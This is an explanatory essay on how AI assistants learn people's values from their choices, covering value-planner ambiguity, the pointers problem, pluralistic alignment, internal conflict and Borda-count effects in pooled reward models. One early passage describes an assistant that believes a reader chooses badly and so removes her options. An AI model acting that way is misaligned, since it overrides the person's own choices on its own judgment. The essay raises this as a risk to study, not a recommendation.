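One reply is to assume a particular model of human error. Say a long summary takes the reader 2 points of effort now and gives her 3 points of understanding next week, while a short one is worth 0. If she counts anything in the future at half its value, the long summary looks worth 1.5 − 2 = −0.5, so she picks the short one. If she chooses on Monday for Friday, both the effort and the benefit are in the future, so the long summary looks worth half of 3 − 2, or 0.5, and she picks it. An assistant that assumes she has this bias can conclude that she would be better off with the long summary. But her choices alone do not show which one was the mistake. Perhaps on Monday she overestimates how diligent she wants to be, and the short summary she would pick on Friday is the right choice.

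Other methods learn a person's errors and values together, starting from the assumption that the person is roughly rational. Armstrong and Mindermann call such assumptions normative, because they concern what counts as acting well and cannot be learned by observing behaviour. They think everyone relies on some normative assumptions. People routinely judge what others want and where others go wrong, and their judgments often agree, so they must share assumptions that they did not get from observation alone.

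An assistant that assumes the wrong model of a reader's errors may misread her values and also take away her choices. Armstrong and Mindermann show in an appendix that once an assistant believes a person chooses badly, it can often best serve the values it attributes to her by taking the choice away. For example, an assistant convinced that the reader likes detail but chooses poorly has a reason to stop offering short summaries. If it is wrong, she can no longer show that by choosing one.

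A second reply is to use other data, starting with what she says. If she says she likes brevity, the assistant can use that alongside her picks. But speech is behaviour too, and her planner could produce that sentence whatever her values are. *Future directions for ambitious value learning* suggests assuming that people's words and actions should mostly agree, with rules for cases where they conflict. It also suggests treating regret as bad, which would help with the reader who picks the short summary and wishes she hadn't.

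Another source of data is how a person reaches a decision. In Armstrong and Mindermann's example, Alice is playing poker against Bob and calls his bet. She may want to win the money, or she may want Bob to win because she hopes to seduce him. Alice has a strong hand, but Bob is playing as if he had a stronger one. If she wants the money, she is judging by her cards and expects to win, whereas if she wants Bob to win, she is judging by his confidence and expects to lose. Observing her reasoning would show which outcome she wants, provided that the observer knew which part of her brain represented the cards and which represented Bob. That requires a further assumption about what her thoughts refer to.

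### When values that are good enough will do

An assistant may not need to know a person's exact reward function. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) works out how much uncertainty about that function remains when the system knows how the person's choices depend on her values. The paper considers every reward function that fits an unlimited amount of a given kind of data. If all of them would lead the system to do the same thing in a task, the uncertainty is harmless for that task.

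Many differences are harmless. Doubling every reward leaves the best policy unchanged. So does potential shaping, which adds

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

to the reward for each step from situation s to situation s′. Here Φ can give any number to each situation, and γ is the discount on later rewards. In effect, the person gains points on reaching a situation and loses them again on leaving it. Over a whole sequence of steps, everything cancels except −Φ of the starting situation, which is the same whatever she does.

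The best action can depend on how strongly a reader prefers one thing to another. Suppose she ranks an accurate long summary first, a short one second, and a long one with an invented figure last. The assistant gets long summaries right 60% of the time and otherwise invents a figure. If the three are worth 3, 2 and 0 to her, attempting a long summary is worth 1.8 on average, so the assistant should write the short one, which is worth 2. If the short one is worth only 1, the assistant should attempt the long one. If she never makes a mistake, her choices can't distinguish these cases, because she ranks the three in the same order in both. If she errs as the Bradley-Terry model describes, her choices reveal more, because the frequency of her errors shows how close the values are. Skalse and colleagues point out that this extra information comes from the assumed formula for her mistakes and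 would not be available under many other formulas.

Harmless uncertainty about a person's values can become serious when the world changes. Suppose an "expand" button produces a good long summary half the time and garbled text otherwise. From how often the reader presses it, the assistant learns that pressing it is worth 1 point to her on average. A good summary might be worth 2 and a garbled one 0 or, implausibly, a good one −8 and a garbled one 10. Both pairs average 1, so both fit her behaviour. If an update then makes the button work nine times out of ten, pressing it is worth 1.8 under the first pair and −6.2 under the second. Skalse and colleagues prove that when the probabilities of an action's possible results change, the action can be given any value by some reward function that fits the old behaviour.

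More data would help here. Watching her use both versions of the button would give two equations for the two unknown values. Asking her to compare a good summary with a garbled one would show that she prefers the good one. Neither would answer Armstrong and Mindermann's argument, because a person who chooses badly can do so in every environment and every comparison.

Optimising less can also limit the damage. *Future directions for ambitious value learning* describes quantilizers, systems that choose at random from the best few per cent of a range of actions instead of always taking the top one. This assumes that most actions in the range are acceptable and that the learned values are only slightly wrong. The essay argues that keeping several hypotheses about a person's values, as Dewey proposed, does not solve the problem. If the assistant gives equal probability to "likes brevity, chooses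 well" and "likes detail, chooses badly", both summaries have an expected value of zero, and no further choice by the person will change the probabilities.

This may not matter much for routine summaries, because an assistant that writes what the reader usually picks leaves her no worse off than her own choices would. The problem becomes serious when the assistant is supposed to choose better than she does, or to choose for her in situations she has never faced.

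### Values about things in her own picture of the world

So far the assistant has known that her values were about the length and accuracy of summaries. In the essay *The Pointers Problem*, Wentworth argues that an assistant cannot assume it knows what a person's values are about. People care about friends, trees and fairness, which are latent variables, meaning parts of their model of the world that they infer from what they see and hear rather than observe directly. But people care about how these things really are, and would not be satisfied by merely believing that their friends are happy.

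Choices reveal little about some of a person's values. Wentworth says he cares about the happiness of people he will never meet. Nothing he does will significantly affect their happiness, so no choice of his can show how much he cares. De Font-Reaulx makes a similar point in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* and concludes that an AI system has to predict most of a person's values from a limited sample.

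The pointers problem is to find what, if anything, the variables in a person's model correspond to in the world or in another model. Some variables have a good match. Trees, for example, form a pattern that any capable observer could discover, because examining one tree tells you something about others. But someone might care about the happiness of ghosts, which may correspond to nothing. The same can happen when an AI assistant summarizes a report. A reader might want to know what the report's author really thinks, even though twelve departments wrote it and nobody holds the view it seems to express. The assistant can't tell her, and inventing an opinion would mislead her.

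A follow-up essay, *The Pointers Problem: Clarifications/Variations*, describes a hypothetical people whose whole morality rests on keeping the ghosts of their ancestors happy. When they learn that there are no ghosts, they might keep their rules about honesty and family but stop using ghosts to justify them. They might also drop the rules, or try to work out which ones they would have accepted anyway. They would not trust their own first reaction. Their earlier choices do not show which response is right, because they had not yet faced the question.

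A person may have no finished set of values for a system to discover. Armstrong and Mindermann note that the order of questions can change how people assess their own values. A commenter on *Future directions for ambitious value learning* asks whether an AI could treat what it learns as "interim" values, held by people who are still working out what they want. An assistant could do this by continuing to ask people about their values and avoiding choices that are hard to reverse. It would still need a way to tell whether a reader has reconsidered or has just got used to what the assistant writes.

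### Noticing that a feature is missing

A system may also lack a concept that the person has. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) describes a person who wants a household robot to carry cups close to the table, so she pushes its arm down. None of the robot's possible reward functions includes distance from the table. An ordinary Bayesian learner would adopt whichever one best explained the push, even if all of them explained it badly.

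Their robot estimates β together with the reward function. If the push is unlikely under every reward function it can represent, its estimate of β falls, and it gives less weight to its interpretation of the push. An assistant could do the same. Suppose it represents only the length of summaries, and the reader picks the long one in ten of twenty choices, with no pattern that length could explain. She actually prefers summaries that name their sources, by 3 points, which would give her twenty picks a probability of more than one in three. Using length alone, the assistant can do no better than treat each pick as a coin toss, which gives them a probability of about one in a million. It can therefore detect that length predicts her picks no better than chance, even though it cannot represent the better explanation.

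In *Feature Expansive Reward Learning* (Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues, 2020), a robot asks for help when it has low confidence in its explanation of a person's correction. In one example, the robot carries a mug over a laptop and the person pushes its arm away. If the robot cannot explain the push, it asks her for "feature traces". For each trace, she moves the arm from directly above the laptop outwards until she is comfortable with the distance. Every position in the trace counts as closer to the laptop than all the later ones, so a trace of 20 positions provides 190 comparisons. A small neural network learns from several traces to score any position for closeness to the laptop. The robot then uses the original push to learn how much she cares about that closeness. In tests on a robot arm and a user study in simulation, this method took less human input than learning from demonstrations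 of the whole task, and the learned rewards generalised better.

The method assumes that the person knows what she was correcting and that the robot's sensors record enough to reconstruct it. A reader could similarly teach an assistant about sourcing by sorting a few summaries from best sourced to worst. It is harder to imagine how she could provide a feature trace for fairness to people she will never meet.

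### Would a larger world model help?

A system with a much larger model of the world would probably already have a concept of naming sources, so nobody would have to teach it. But it would also have many other concepts and would have to find out which one the reader cares about. If it considers a thousand unrelated yes-or-no features, and each has a half chance of matching any given pick, about one of them will match ten picks in a row by chance. The system could adopt that feature with high confidence and never ask the reader. In the cup study, Bobu and colleagues warn that the more a robot can represent, the more easily it will mistake a missing concept for slight noise in the person's behaviour.

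More picks would eliminate most accidental matches, since each new pick rules out about half of those left. Features that usually go together are harder to separate. In the laptop study, Bobu and colleagues had trouble training on the positions and orientations of objects together because of accidental correlations, and reported results for training on one or the other. Longer summaries may likewise usually name more sources. To learn whether the reader cares about length or sources, the assistant would have to show her short summaries with sources and long ones without.

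A model more accurate than a person's may also lack one of her concepts. The follow-up to Wentworth's essay gives the example of depression, which many psychologists regard as a set of symptoms that reinforce one another, with no single underlying condition. An AI system could model all these links without having a variable for depression, even though the person it serves wants her depression to go away. Wentworth concludes that the system is stuck, because her model may be wrong about the world and her values may not be defined in the system's own model.

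This seems too strong, because a large enough model could contain detailed accounts of both the symptoms and how she thinks about them. The model would still need a rule connecting the two accounts. The follow-up essay proposes a rule based on her own judgment, under which the system uses models that she believes track what she cares about, even if they do so better than she can. For example, she might trust an outstanding psychiatrist's view of how depressed she is over her own. The system would then have to earn her trust without deceiving her, and her beliefs about whom to trust can also be mistaken.

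A larger model cannot remove the ambiguity between values and planners, because Armstrong and Mindermann show that it remains even with perfect knowledge of the reader's behaviour and environment. A larger model could help indirectly. If trained on what people write, it would also learn how they judge each other's wants and mistakes, and could take over the assumptions they share without anyone having to specify them. But people do not share all of these assumptions. Armstrong and Mindermann cite research in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. They also cite an experiment in which people disagreed about the rational choice between gambles, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument for the other side. A system that learned from all these people would still have to choose whose idea of a mistake to apply to the reader.

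## Plural values, between people and within one person

An assistant shows a hundred readers the same two summaries of a report, and sixty pick the short one. Even if nobody made a mistake, the readers' values could have produced this split in several ways.

The readers may have different reward functions, with sixty wanting brevity and forty wanting detail. Or they may have the same values but be in different circumstances. If everyone wants the short summary when hurried and the long one otherwise, the split shows only that sixty were in a hurry. Each reader may also be divided within herself. She thinks a summary should be complete and should not waste her time, and neither standard overrides the other. When she has to choose, she picks the short one six times out of ten.

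Asking the same readers about a similar report would help tell these cases apart. For the table below, we assume that each reader has a 60% chance of being in a hurry on any given day, and that a divided reader makes a new decision each time.

| Why the picks differ | Readers who switch on another day | Readers who switch in the same circumstances |
|---|---|---|
| Different reward functions | 0 | 0 |
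| Different circumstances | About 48 | 0 |
| Conflicting standards within each reader | About 48 | About 48 |

Real results would be less clear, because people remember their first answers and like to be consistent.

The distinction matters because each case requires something different from the assistant. If readers have different reward functions, it has to learn which reader has which function. If their circumstances differ, it has to find out who is in a hurry. Neither would help with a divided reader, who would still be undecided even if the assistant knew everything about her identity and schedule. People sometimes propose avoiding the whole problem by giving each person her own assistant. *AI, Pluralism, and (Social) Compensation* (2024) points out that this assumes each person has stable and precise values, when in practice people's values vary with time and context.

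Some philosophers think conflict among a person's values is permanent. *The Specification Trap* (2025) presents value pluralism as a claim about values themselves, so that even a perfectly informed and rational person would face conflicts she could resolve only by giving up something important. The rest of this section needs only the weaker claim that people often have not resolved such conflicts when someone asks them to choose.

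### Telling plural values from mistakes

Some disagreement between annotators is just error. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) counts a label as an error if the annotator gave it for an invalid reason, such as carelessness, a misread instruction or a fault in the interface. It cites an analysis of two public preference datasets, MultiPref and HelpSteer2, in which annotators disagreed on over 30% of the examples. The analysis attributed fewer than a quarter of these disagreements to pure error.

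One way to find the errors is to ask people for their reasons. For *VariErr NLI* (2024), four annotators judged whether the first sentence in each of 500 pairs implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. They explained each label in one sentence, producing 1,933 pairs of labels and explanations. *EVADE* (2025) describes a second round in which they judged whether the explanations supported the labels. The same check would work for summaries. If a reader picks the long summary "because it gives the revenue figure" and only the short one gives it, she has made a mistake. If she picks it because she likes to see the exceptions, her reason supports her choice even if nobody else shares it. The check is less reliable for people who choose first and think of a respectable reason afterwards.

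Statistics can also help when the same annotators label many items. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) separates variation due to item difficulty, lasting differences between annotators, and the tendency of particular pairs of annotators to agree or disagree. In its case study, certain pairs consistently agreed and others consistently disagreed, which random slips would not produce. But a consistent difference could still come from a mistake, such as two annotators misreading the instructions in the same way.

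Readers can also disagree about facts while wanting the same thing. Suppose two readers both want an accurate summary of a company's results. One believes the company made a profit and picks the summary that reports a profit, while the other believes it made a loss and picks the summary that reports a loss. Once they have both seen the accounts, they should agree. If they still disagree when they have the same information and accept the same facts, they probably differ in values.

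This test does not always give a clear answer. Suppose a supply contract lets the supplier raise its prices if fuel costs double, and the short summary leaves this out. One reader calls the summary inaccurate, while another calls it accurate and the clause trivial. They might disagree about how likely fuel costs are to double. But even if both accept a figure of 2% a year, the first reader may still think that an accurate summary has to mention a 2% risk and that the second reader is mistaken, while the second thinks they have different priorities. *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* (2026) describes disagreements of this kind, which facts cannot settle because they are partly about which facts matter and how. The assistant could tell both readers the 2% figure, which would settle the factual part of their disagreement. It should not treat the rest as an error by either reader,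 although it can still treat an invented clause as an error no matter who approves of it.

### Three aims for a system that serves many people

An assistant that knows its readers have different values still has to decide what to do about those differences. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three aims.

The first, Overton pluralism, is to cover the full range of reasonable answers. It is named after the Overton window, the range of ideas that the public considers acceptable at a given time. If a reader asks whether a report's proposal is good, an Overton-pluralistic assistant gives every reasonable assessment instead of choosing one. Sorensen and colleagues count an answer as reasonable if there is suggestive but inconclusive evidence for it, or if a significant part of the population would agree with it. The second condition could admit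 a popular falsehood, but they allow for further restrictions and warn that a badly defined window would lead to false balance.

In steerable pluralism, an assistant adapts faithfully to a chosen perspective, such as a value, a culture or a school of thought. It might summarise a housing report for someone who cares most about tenants, then again for someone who cares most about public spending. Somebody has to decide which perspectives to allow. If developers define a perspective too broadly, the assistant may stereotype the people who hold it.

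Distributional pluralism means giving each answer as often as a particular population would give it. This is useful for predicting survey results, but it can serve individuals poorly. If 60% of readers want short summaries and the assistant randomly writes short ones 60% of the time, readers get the kind they want 52% of the time on average (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4). Writing short summaries for everyone would satisfy 60% of them. Sorensen and colleagues note that distributional pluralism also requires choosing a population, and that a general-purpose chatbot has no obvious one.

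Sorensen and colleagues suspected that alignment training makes models worse at matching a population, and tested this by comparing models' answers to multiple-choice survey questions with people's. They used the Jensen-Shannon distance, which is 0 when two sets of answers have the same frequencies and grows as they diverge. For respondents in the United States, the distance rose after alignment training from 0.36 to 0.52 for one version of Google's Gemma, from 0.37 to 0.53 for one version of Meta's Llama 2, and from 0.40 to 0.42 for OpenAI's GPT-3. The one exception was GPT-3 on a personality questionnaire. They could not confirm that the two versions of GPT-3 they compared were the same model before and after alignment training.

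Lake et al. (2024), in *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism*, interpret the loss of variety differently. They found that aligned models give longer answers, each covering what several of the original model's answers would have covered, and that training removes irrelevant and unhelpful material. On their account, most of the variety has moved from differences between answers into each answer. This is plausible for open-ended questions, but it does not explain the survey results, because a multiple-choice answer can express only one view. All these models are several generations old.

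Sorensen and colleagues also propose tests for pluralism. In one kind, a model's scores on several objectives are reported separately, so that anyone who combines them has to say how. Another kind measures whether a model can adjust to different trade-offs between the objectives. A third kind uses a jury, in which each person scores a response and an explicit formula combines the scores. Suppose one reader gives a long summary 9 and another gives it 1, while both give a medium one 4. The long summary has the higher average, 5 to 4, but the medium one wins, 4 to 1, if the formula counts only the lowest score each summary receives. Both formulas assume that the two readers' scores are on the same scale. Sorensen and colleagues also acknowledge that tests of trade-offs are incompatible with the view, common among philosophers who accept value pluralism, that people cannot trade some values against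 others at all.

### How researchers test the three aims

Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, argue that a claim about pluralism must specify both an aim and whose judgments count. They survey 70 works and sort them by aim and by the group of people each uses as its standard, but only 29 specify both clearly enough to be sorted. Some of these appear more than once, giving 38 entries.

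| Aim | Evidence it needs | Population as a whole | Country or region | Subgroup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overton | The answer includes the views people support and few others | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Steerable | Answers move towards what the chosen people or values imply | 0 | 7 | 9 |
| Distributional | Answers are as frequent as they are among the people surveyed | 3 | 10 | 5 |

Their example is whether a city should expand its car-free streets. An Overton test checks whether the system covers the positions residents support, such as expanding the streets widely, expanding them with exemptions, or leaving them as they are. A steerable test might check whether the system coherently puts access for people with limited mobility first when told to. A distributional test checks whether its answers split in the same proportions as the residents', for instance 50%, 30% and 20%.

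Systems can appear to pass each of these tests when they have failed. A system can seem to cover more views by inventing some, so Wu and Bodhwani pair coverage with validity, the share of the listed views that people support. If residents hold five views and the system lists six, four of which are among the five, its coverage is 4/5 but its validity is 4/6. A system that changes its answers when told to write for elderly readers may only be moving towards a stereotype, so a test of steerability has to compare the new answers with what elderly people say. A system can also match a whole population while getting every group in it wrong. Suppose 80% of one group and 20% of another, equally large group want long summaries. A system that reversed the two figures would still get the overall share of 50% right.

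The empty cells show where evidence is missing. None of the works tests whether a system covers the views that people in a particular country or subgroup consider reasonable. Wu and Bodhwani caution that the counts reflect which works they found and how they sorted them, and that the empty steerable cell in particular depends on their sorting rules.

Researchers disagree about whether personalisation is a form of pluralism. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) treats it as steerable pluralism, with the individual user's values as the chosen perspective. Wu and Bodhwani treat it as a related but separate subject, because predicting what one user prefers does not show that a system represents disagreement among many people. The dispute is mostly about labels, but developers could use the labels to claim too much. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Plurality of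 Value Pluralism and AI Value Alignment*, warns of "pluralistic value-washing", in which a superficial appeal to pluralism hides the fact that a system serves a single set of values. She also argues that there is no single correct way to implement pluralism.

### One person with several priorities

All three aims are easiest to apply when each person has a settled view for the system to cover, follow or count. If a divided reader has to choose and picks the short summary, a distributional system counts her the same as someone who has no doubts about wanting short summaries.

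Flanigan and Si (2026), in *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*, study how a system could learn from a person who is divided in this way. They consider a decision rule F, a policy that gives one fixed output for each possible case. Researchers have tried to learn such rules for allocating kidneys to patients and food to food banks, usually by describing one case at a time and asking a person which of two outputs they would prefer.

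In Flanigan and Si's model, a person has several priorities. Each priority has a utility function uⱼ(F), which ranks whole decision rules from best to worst, and a weight ωⱼ for its importance to her. The weights sum to 1. In their running example, a rule must choose which of two groups of people to spare from a runaway trolley. One priority is to save as many people as possible, which scores a rule by how often it spares the larger group. Another is to save members of her family. A third is proportionality, which scores a rule by how close each protected group's share of the harm is to the share she considers right.

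To answer a question about one case, the person has to work out what her priorities for the whole rule imply there. For each priority, she compares two rules that differ only in this case:

Δⱼ = uⱼ(F with output y here) − uⱼ(F with output z here).

Here F is the background rule, which determines what happens in every other case. Nobody has told her what it is, so Flanigan and Si assume that she considers every possible background rule and combines the differences into one number for each priority, for example by averaging them.

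If the priority is to save as many people as possible, sparing the larger group in this case improves the background rule by the same amount whatever the rule does in other cases. Flanigan and Si call such priorities perfectly separable. Proportionality is not separable, because whether one more harm to a group is too many depends on how much the rule harms that group in other cases.

### Why single choices can hide a concern for balance

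Suppose an assistant prepares a weekly bulletin for two weeks. Each issue has room for one long summary of a report from either the sales department or the research department. The editor wants each department to get one. A rule for choosing the reports scores 1 if it does this, and 0 if it gives both long summaries to the same department.

The assistant asks which department should get the long summary this week. If research will get it next week, the editor should choose sales, which raises the score from 0 to 1. If sales will get it next week, she should choose research, which raises the score by the same amount. Half of the possible background rules favour sales and half favour research, by equal margins, so her concern for balance gives her no reason to prefer either department. The same is true when the assistant asks about next week.

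Suppose the editor also likes the sales department a little. She gives balance a weight of 0.9 and her liking for sales a weight of 0.1. Balance cancels out of every answer, so her picks reveal only her preference for sales. A learner that fits a Bradley-Terry model to her picks will give sales the long summary in both weeks. By her own weights, this rule scores 0.1, while giving each department one long summary scores 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.5, or 0.95. The learned rule fits her answers perfectly, but the more she cares about balance, the worse it is for her.

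Flanigan and Si work through almost the same example, with two people sharing two goods and a priority for helping whoever is worse off. They prove in general that when the evidence for a priority cancels exactly in every case, no number of single-case comparisons can reveal its weight. This limit applies to any learner, even one that knows the priority might exist.

When the evidence cancels only partly, the learner can misread what is left. Suppose the editor thinks research should get 60% of the long summaries and sales 40%, and scores a rule as minus the sum of the squared differences from these targets. Giving each department one long summary scores −0.02, giving both to research scores −0.32, and giving both to sales scores −0.72. If sales gets next week's, choosing research this week scores 0.70 higher than choosing sales. If research gets next week's, choosing sales scores 0.30 higher.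 Choosing research therefore scores higher on average, and the editor tends to choose it both times. The learner concludes that she wants research to get every long summary, although she would rather each department had one.

These results depend on how people handle their uncertainty about the other cases. Flanigan and Si assume that people treat every background rule alike. A real editor might remember that research had the long summary last week and choose sales this week, then research the next. Her picks would be evidence of her concern for balance, but a learner that considered each week separately would see an even split and conclude that she did not care. The assistant could find out by asking about a whole rule, such as whether she would like the departments to take turns.

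### A mother and a thousand strangers

Single-case questions can be difficult even when all a person's priorities are separable. In Flanigan and Si's central example, a trolley will hit either the person's mother or 1,000 strangers. The priority of protecting family strongly favours saving the mother, while the priority of saving as many people as possible strongly favours saving the strangers. The person may have no answer they would endorse.

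Most choice models subtract the evidence for one option from the evidence for the other. Flanigan and Si keep the two totals separate. Let s⁺ be the weighted evidence for sparing the mother and s⁻ the weighted evidence for sparing the strangers. The sum r = s⁺ + s⁻ measures how much is at stake for the person, and the difference κ = s⁺ − s⁻ measures how clearly one side wins. Two thresholds then determine her state of mind:

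- If r is below the first threshold, she is indifferent.
- If r is high enough but the size of κ is less than a set fraction of r, she is in conflict.
- Otherwise, she has a clear preference.

Suppose s⁺ is 0.5 and s⁻ is 0.4, so r is 0.9 and κ is 0.1. If a clear preference requires a difference of at least a quarter of r, or 0.225, she is in conflict. If the trolley were about to hit either an old sandwich or a plastic bag, both totals would be close to 0 and she would be indifferent.

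Bradley-Terry uses only the difference between s⁺ and s⁻, so it treats the choice between the mother and the strangers like a mild preference with nothing against it, where s⁺ is 0.1 and s⁻ is 0. Flanigan and Si prove that Bradley-Terry and similar models are the special case of their model in which every priority is perfectly separable and both thresholds are zero. If the priorities are separable, the background rule has no effect, and the person's weighted priorities add up to a single score for each output in each case. If the thresholds are zero, she always has a preference, however small the difference, and any hesitation appears only as random error. Bradley-Terry can therefore represent a person who cares about several things, but not one whose priorities concern the pattern of decisions as a whole or leave her unable to decide.

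Some evidence suggests that people do experience this kind of conflict. Flanigan and Si analysed interviews from an earlier study in which 20 people each talked through three choices about who should receive a kidney. One participant had to choose between a patient who would live 10 more years and had one dependent, and a patient who would live 20 more years and had none. They said, "I wouldn't sleep well after making this decision." Flanigan and Si looked for signs of indecision, such as going back and forth or saying that the choice was hard. They found at least one sign in 18 of the 20 people, and signs on at least two of the three choices in 8. Some of this may be the ordinary hedging of people thinking aloud, so the figures probably overstate how often people were unable to decide.

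### What forced choices cost

Flanigan and Si used simulations to estimate the damage when undecided people have to choose. In each case, the rule had to select one of five candidates, described by five features. Each of the 40 simulated people had a random weight for each feature and a threshold that made indecision fairly common. The learner assumed that everyone answered according to the Bradley-Terry model. People did so when they had a clear preference, but otherwise they chose in one of three ways.

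| How the person settles indecision | Average loss | Worst-case loss |
|---|---|---|
| Tosses a coin | 0.5% | 21% |
| Follows the most important priority that gives a clear answer | 1.1% | 17% |
| Picks the candidate most like themselves | 2.6% | 39% |

The average loss is the value lost through the learned rule's choices, relative to the typical gap between the best and worst candidates. The worst-case loss is the largest loss the rule could cause in any possible case, as a share of the largest such gap.

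The average losses are small because a rule can be wrong about someone's weights and still usually select the right candidate. An assistant that writes routine summaries could probably ignore these losses, but the worst cases would be harder to ignore for a hospital allocating kidneys. Flanigan and Si found the worst cases by searching all possible cases and do not say how often they would occur.

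Picking the candidate most like oneself does the most damage because it pushes the learned weights in a consistent direction, whereas coin tosses add error without favouring any feature. In 35 of the 40 runs, the learner gave too much weight to features that the simulated person happened to have. The person might reject this bias if someone pointed it out, but the learner treats it as one of her values.

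### Letting people say that they cannot decide

The simplest remedy is to add a button for "I can't decide". In a second set of simulations, Flanigan and Si compared learners that chose each question to be as informative as possible. They measured error as the sum of the differences between the learned and true weights, which can be at most 2. With both thresholds at 0.4, a learner that could use reports of indecision brought its error below 0.05 after about 25 questions, and to 0.014 after 100. A learner that discarded the undecided answers still had an error of 0.34 after 100 questions.

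Forced choices did worse even when people made them exactly as Bradley-Terry assumes, with an error of 0.16 after 100 questions. A report of conflict shows the learner that the two sides are close. For example, if a person has only two priorities and they pull equally hard in opposite directions, a report of conflict means that each has a weight between 0.3 and 0.7. A single forced choice shows only which of them probably has the larger weight. Asking people whether they were in conflict or merely indifferent hardly changed how fast the learner learned. Forced choices did better only at the highest thresholds, where people were undecided about so many questions that their reports contained little information.

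All of these respondents were simulated, and they reported their indecision honestly, apart from some random error. Flanigan and Si acknowledge that real people may overuse the button to avoid the effort of deciding. If a hurried reader pressed it every time because she had no time to read, the assistant would wrongly conclude that completeness and brevity are about equally important to her. It might notice that she presses it as often for easy choices as for hard ones, but it would need to model effort as well as conflict. Flanigan and Si also note that the advantage may be smaller if the learner cannot choose its questions. An assistant usually cannot, because it receives feedback on whatever its readers request.

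A further difficulty with measuring success by a weighted sum of a person's priorities is that the sum always determines how much of one priority would make up for a loss in another, which a person in conflict has not decided. Flanigan and Si use the sum as a convenient way to measure losses and do not claim that the person would most prefer the rule with the highest sum. But *The Specification Trap* argues that any system that has to act faces the same problem, because it must weight the values implicitly, break ties arbitrarily, or ask a person each time, and asking is impractical for many decisions. For summaries, asking may be practical when conflict is rare, and a reader who is unsure can often have both versions.

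Flanigan and Si suggest asking people about their priorities before asking them to choose. The editor would say that she wants both departments to get a turn. The assistant would convert this into a score for whole rules and use her later choices only to estimate how much each priority matters to her. If her stated priorities did not explain a choice, the assistant could ask why and add to the list. This method would not recover the weight of a priority that cancels out of every individual choice, so the assistant would also have to ask her about whole rules. Translating her words into scores is another weak point. "Both departments should get a turn" could mean equal numbers of long summaries, equal numbers of words, or no more than two weeks in a row for either department. Flanigan and Si point out that the editor herself may not know which she means.

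## What a single pooled score learns from people who disagree

Standard training fits a single reward function to readers' pooled choices. When the readers have different reward functions, the result must be a compromise, but it may not be their average. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) shows this with an example about summaries.

Their readers belong to three equally common user types, each a group of people with the same reward function.

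| User type | Short | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detail readers | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Brevity readers | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Moderate readers | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Average | 4/3 | 1 | 4/3 |

The medium summary has the lowest average reward. Suppose the assistant shows a random reader the medium and long summaries, and she chooses according to the Bradley-Terry model. A detail reader picks medium with probability 0.047, while brevity and moderate readers each pick it with probability 0.731. Overall, medium wins 50.3% of the time. It beats the short summary just as often, so a reward model fitted to the pooled picks gives medium the highest score. DPO also favours medium.

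This happens because the logistic curve flattens out. A detail reader dislikes medium three times as strongly as the other readers like it, but her probability moves only about twice as far from one half, so two mild preferences outweigh one strong one.

The margin is so small that it would take about 100,000 comparisons of medium with long to tell it from a tie. But it depends on how reliably people choose. If all the rewards in the table were twice as large, readers would make fewer errors and medium would win 59% of the time. If the rewards were half as large, medium would win 48% of the time and so lose overall. Medium has the lowest average reward in all three cases.

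Training can also magnify a small margin. According to the survey *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* by Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), many developers keep only the majority's choice for each pair before fitting, which would turn 50.3% into 100%. Even without that step, reinforcement learning can turn a small difference in score into a large difference in behaviour. Here the fitted score for medium summaries is 0.013 above the others. If the assistant starts by writing each length a third of the time, and the penalty for drifting from that policy has a weight of 0.01, it ends up writing medium ones 64% of the time.

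### Counting wins

In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved a general result about such compromises. They write a person's utility for a response a as u(a, z), where z is the hidden context. This can include the reader's identity and circumstances, the instructions an annotator received, or a momentary lapse. The learner has access only to how often people choose one response over another across all contexts.

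They proved that the fitted score ranks responses by Borda count, the share of comparisons a response wins against the alternatives it appears with. The name comes from a voting rule that Jean-Charles de Borda proposed in the 18th century. Halpern and colleagues give a short proof. Let σ be the logistic function and r the fitted score. At the best fit, the average win rate that the model predicts for each response equals the one in the data:

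Borda count of y = the average of σ(r(y) − r(z)) over the alternatives z.

The right-hand side is the same increasing function of r(y) for every response, so a response with a higher Borda count must have a higher score. Halpern and colleagues trace the equation to Zermelo's 1929 work on tournament results.

The theorem assumes that data is unlimited and that each response's score can vary independently. In a real reward model, the scores all depend on the same parameters, and the result can be worse than Borda count. Halpern and colleagues describe a proof by Ge and colleagues that a reward model whose score is a weighted sum of fixed features can rank one response above another that every annotator prefers.

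Borda count favours responses that many people find acceptable over responses that some people love and others dislike. That may be reasonable for a bulletin that everyone has to read. Siththaranjan and colleagues illustrate the danger of this preference with an assistant that helps students apply to college. Most of its users have high incomes and would rather read about something other than the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Training on pooled feedback teaches the assistant to mention the grant less, which helps most users slightly but greatly harms the students who need it.

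People who understand the rule may also have a reason to misreport their preferences. In the summary example, detail readers pick medium over long about 5% of the time. If they all always picked long instead, the long summary would have the highest Borda count. Brevity readers could respond in the same way.

### The winner can depend on what people compare

*What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) starts from the data instead of assuming that scores exist. For each document and pair of summaries, comparison data encode the probability that one summary beats the other. A single Bradley-Terry model can reproduce these probabilities only if, for any three summaries y, z and w of the same document, the odds of y beating z times the odds of z beating w equal the odds of y beating w.

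The pooled picks in the summary example pass this test. The odds are 1.013 for medium over short, 1 for short over long, and 1.013 for medium over long. One reward function fits them perfectly, so checking the model's fit would not reveal that the readers disagree.

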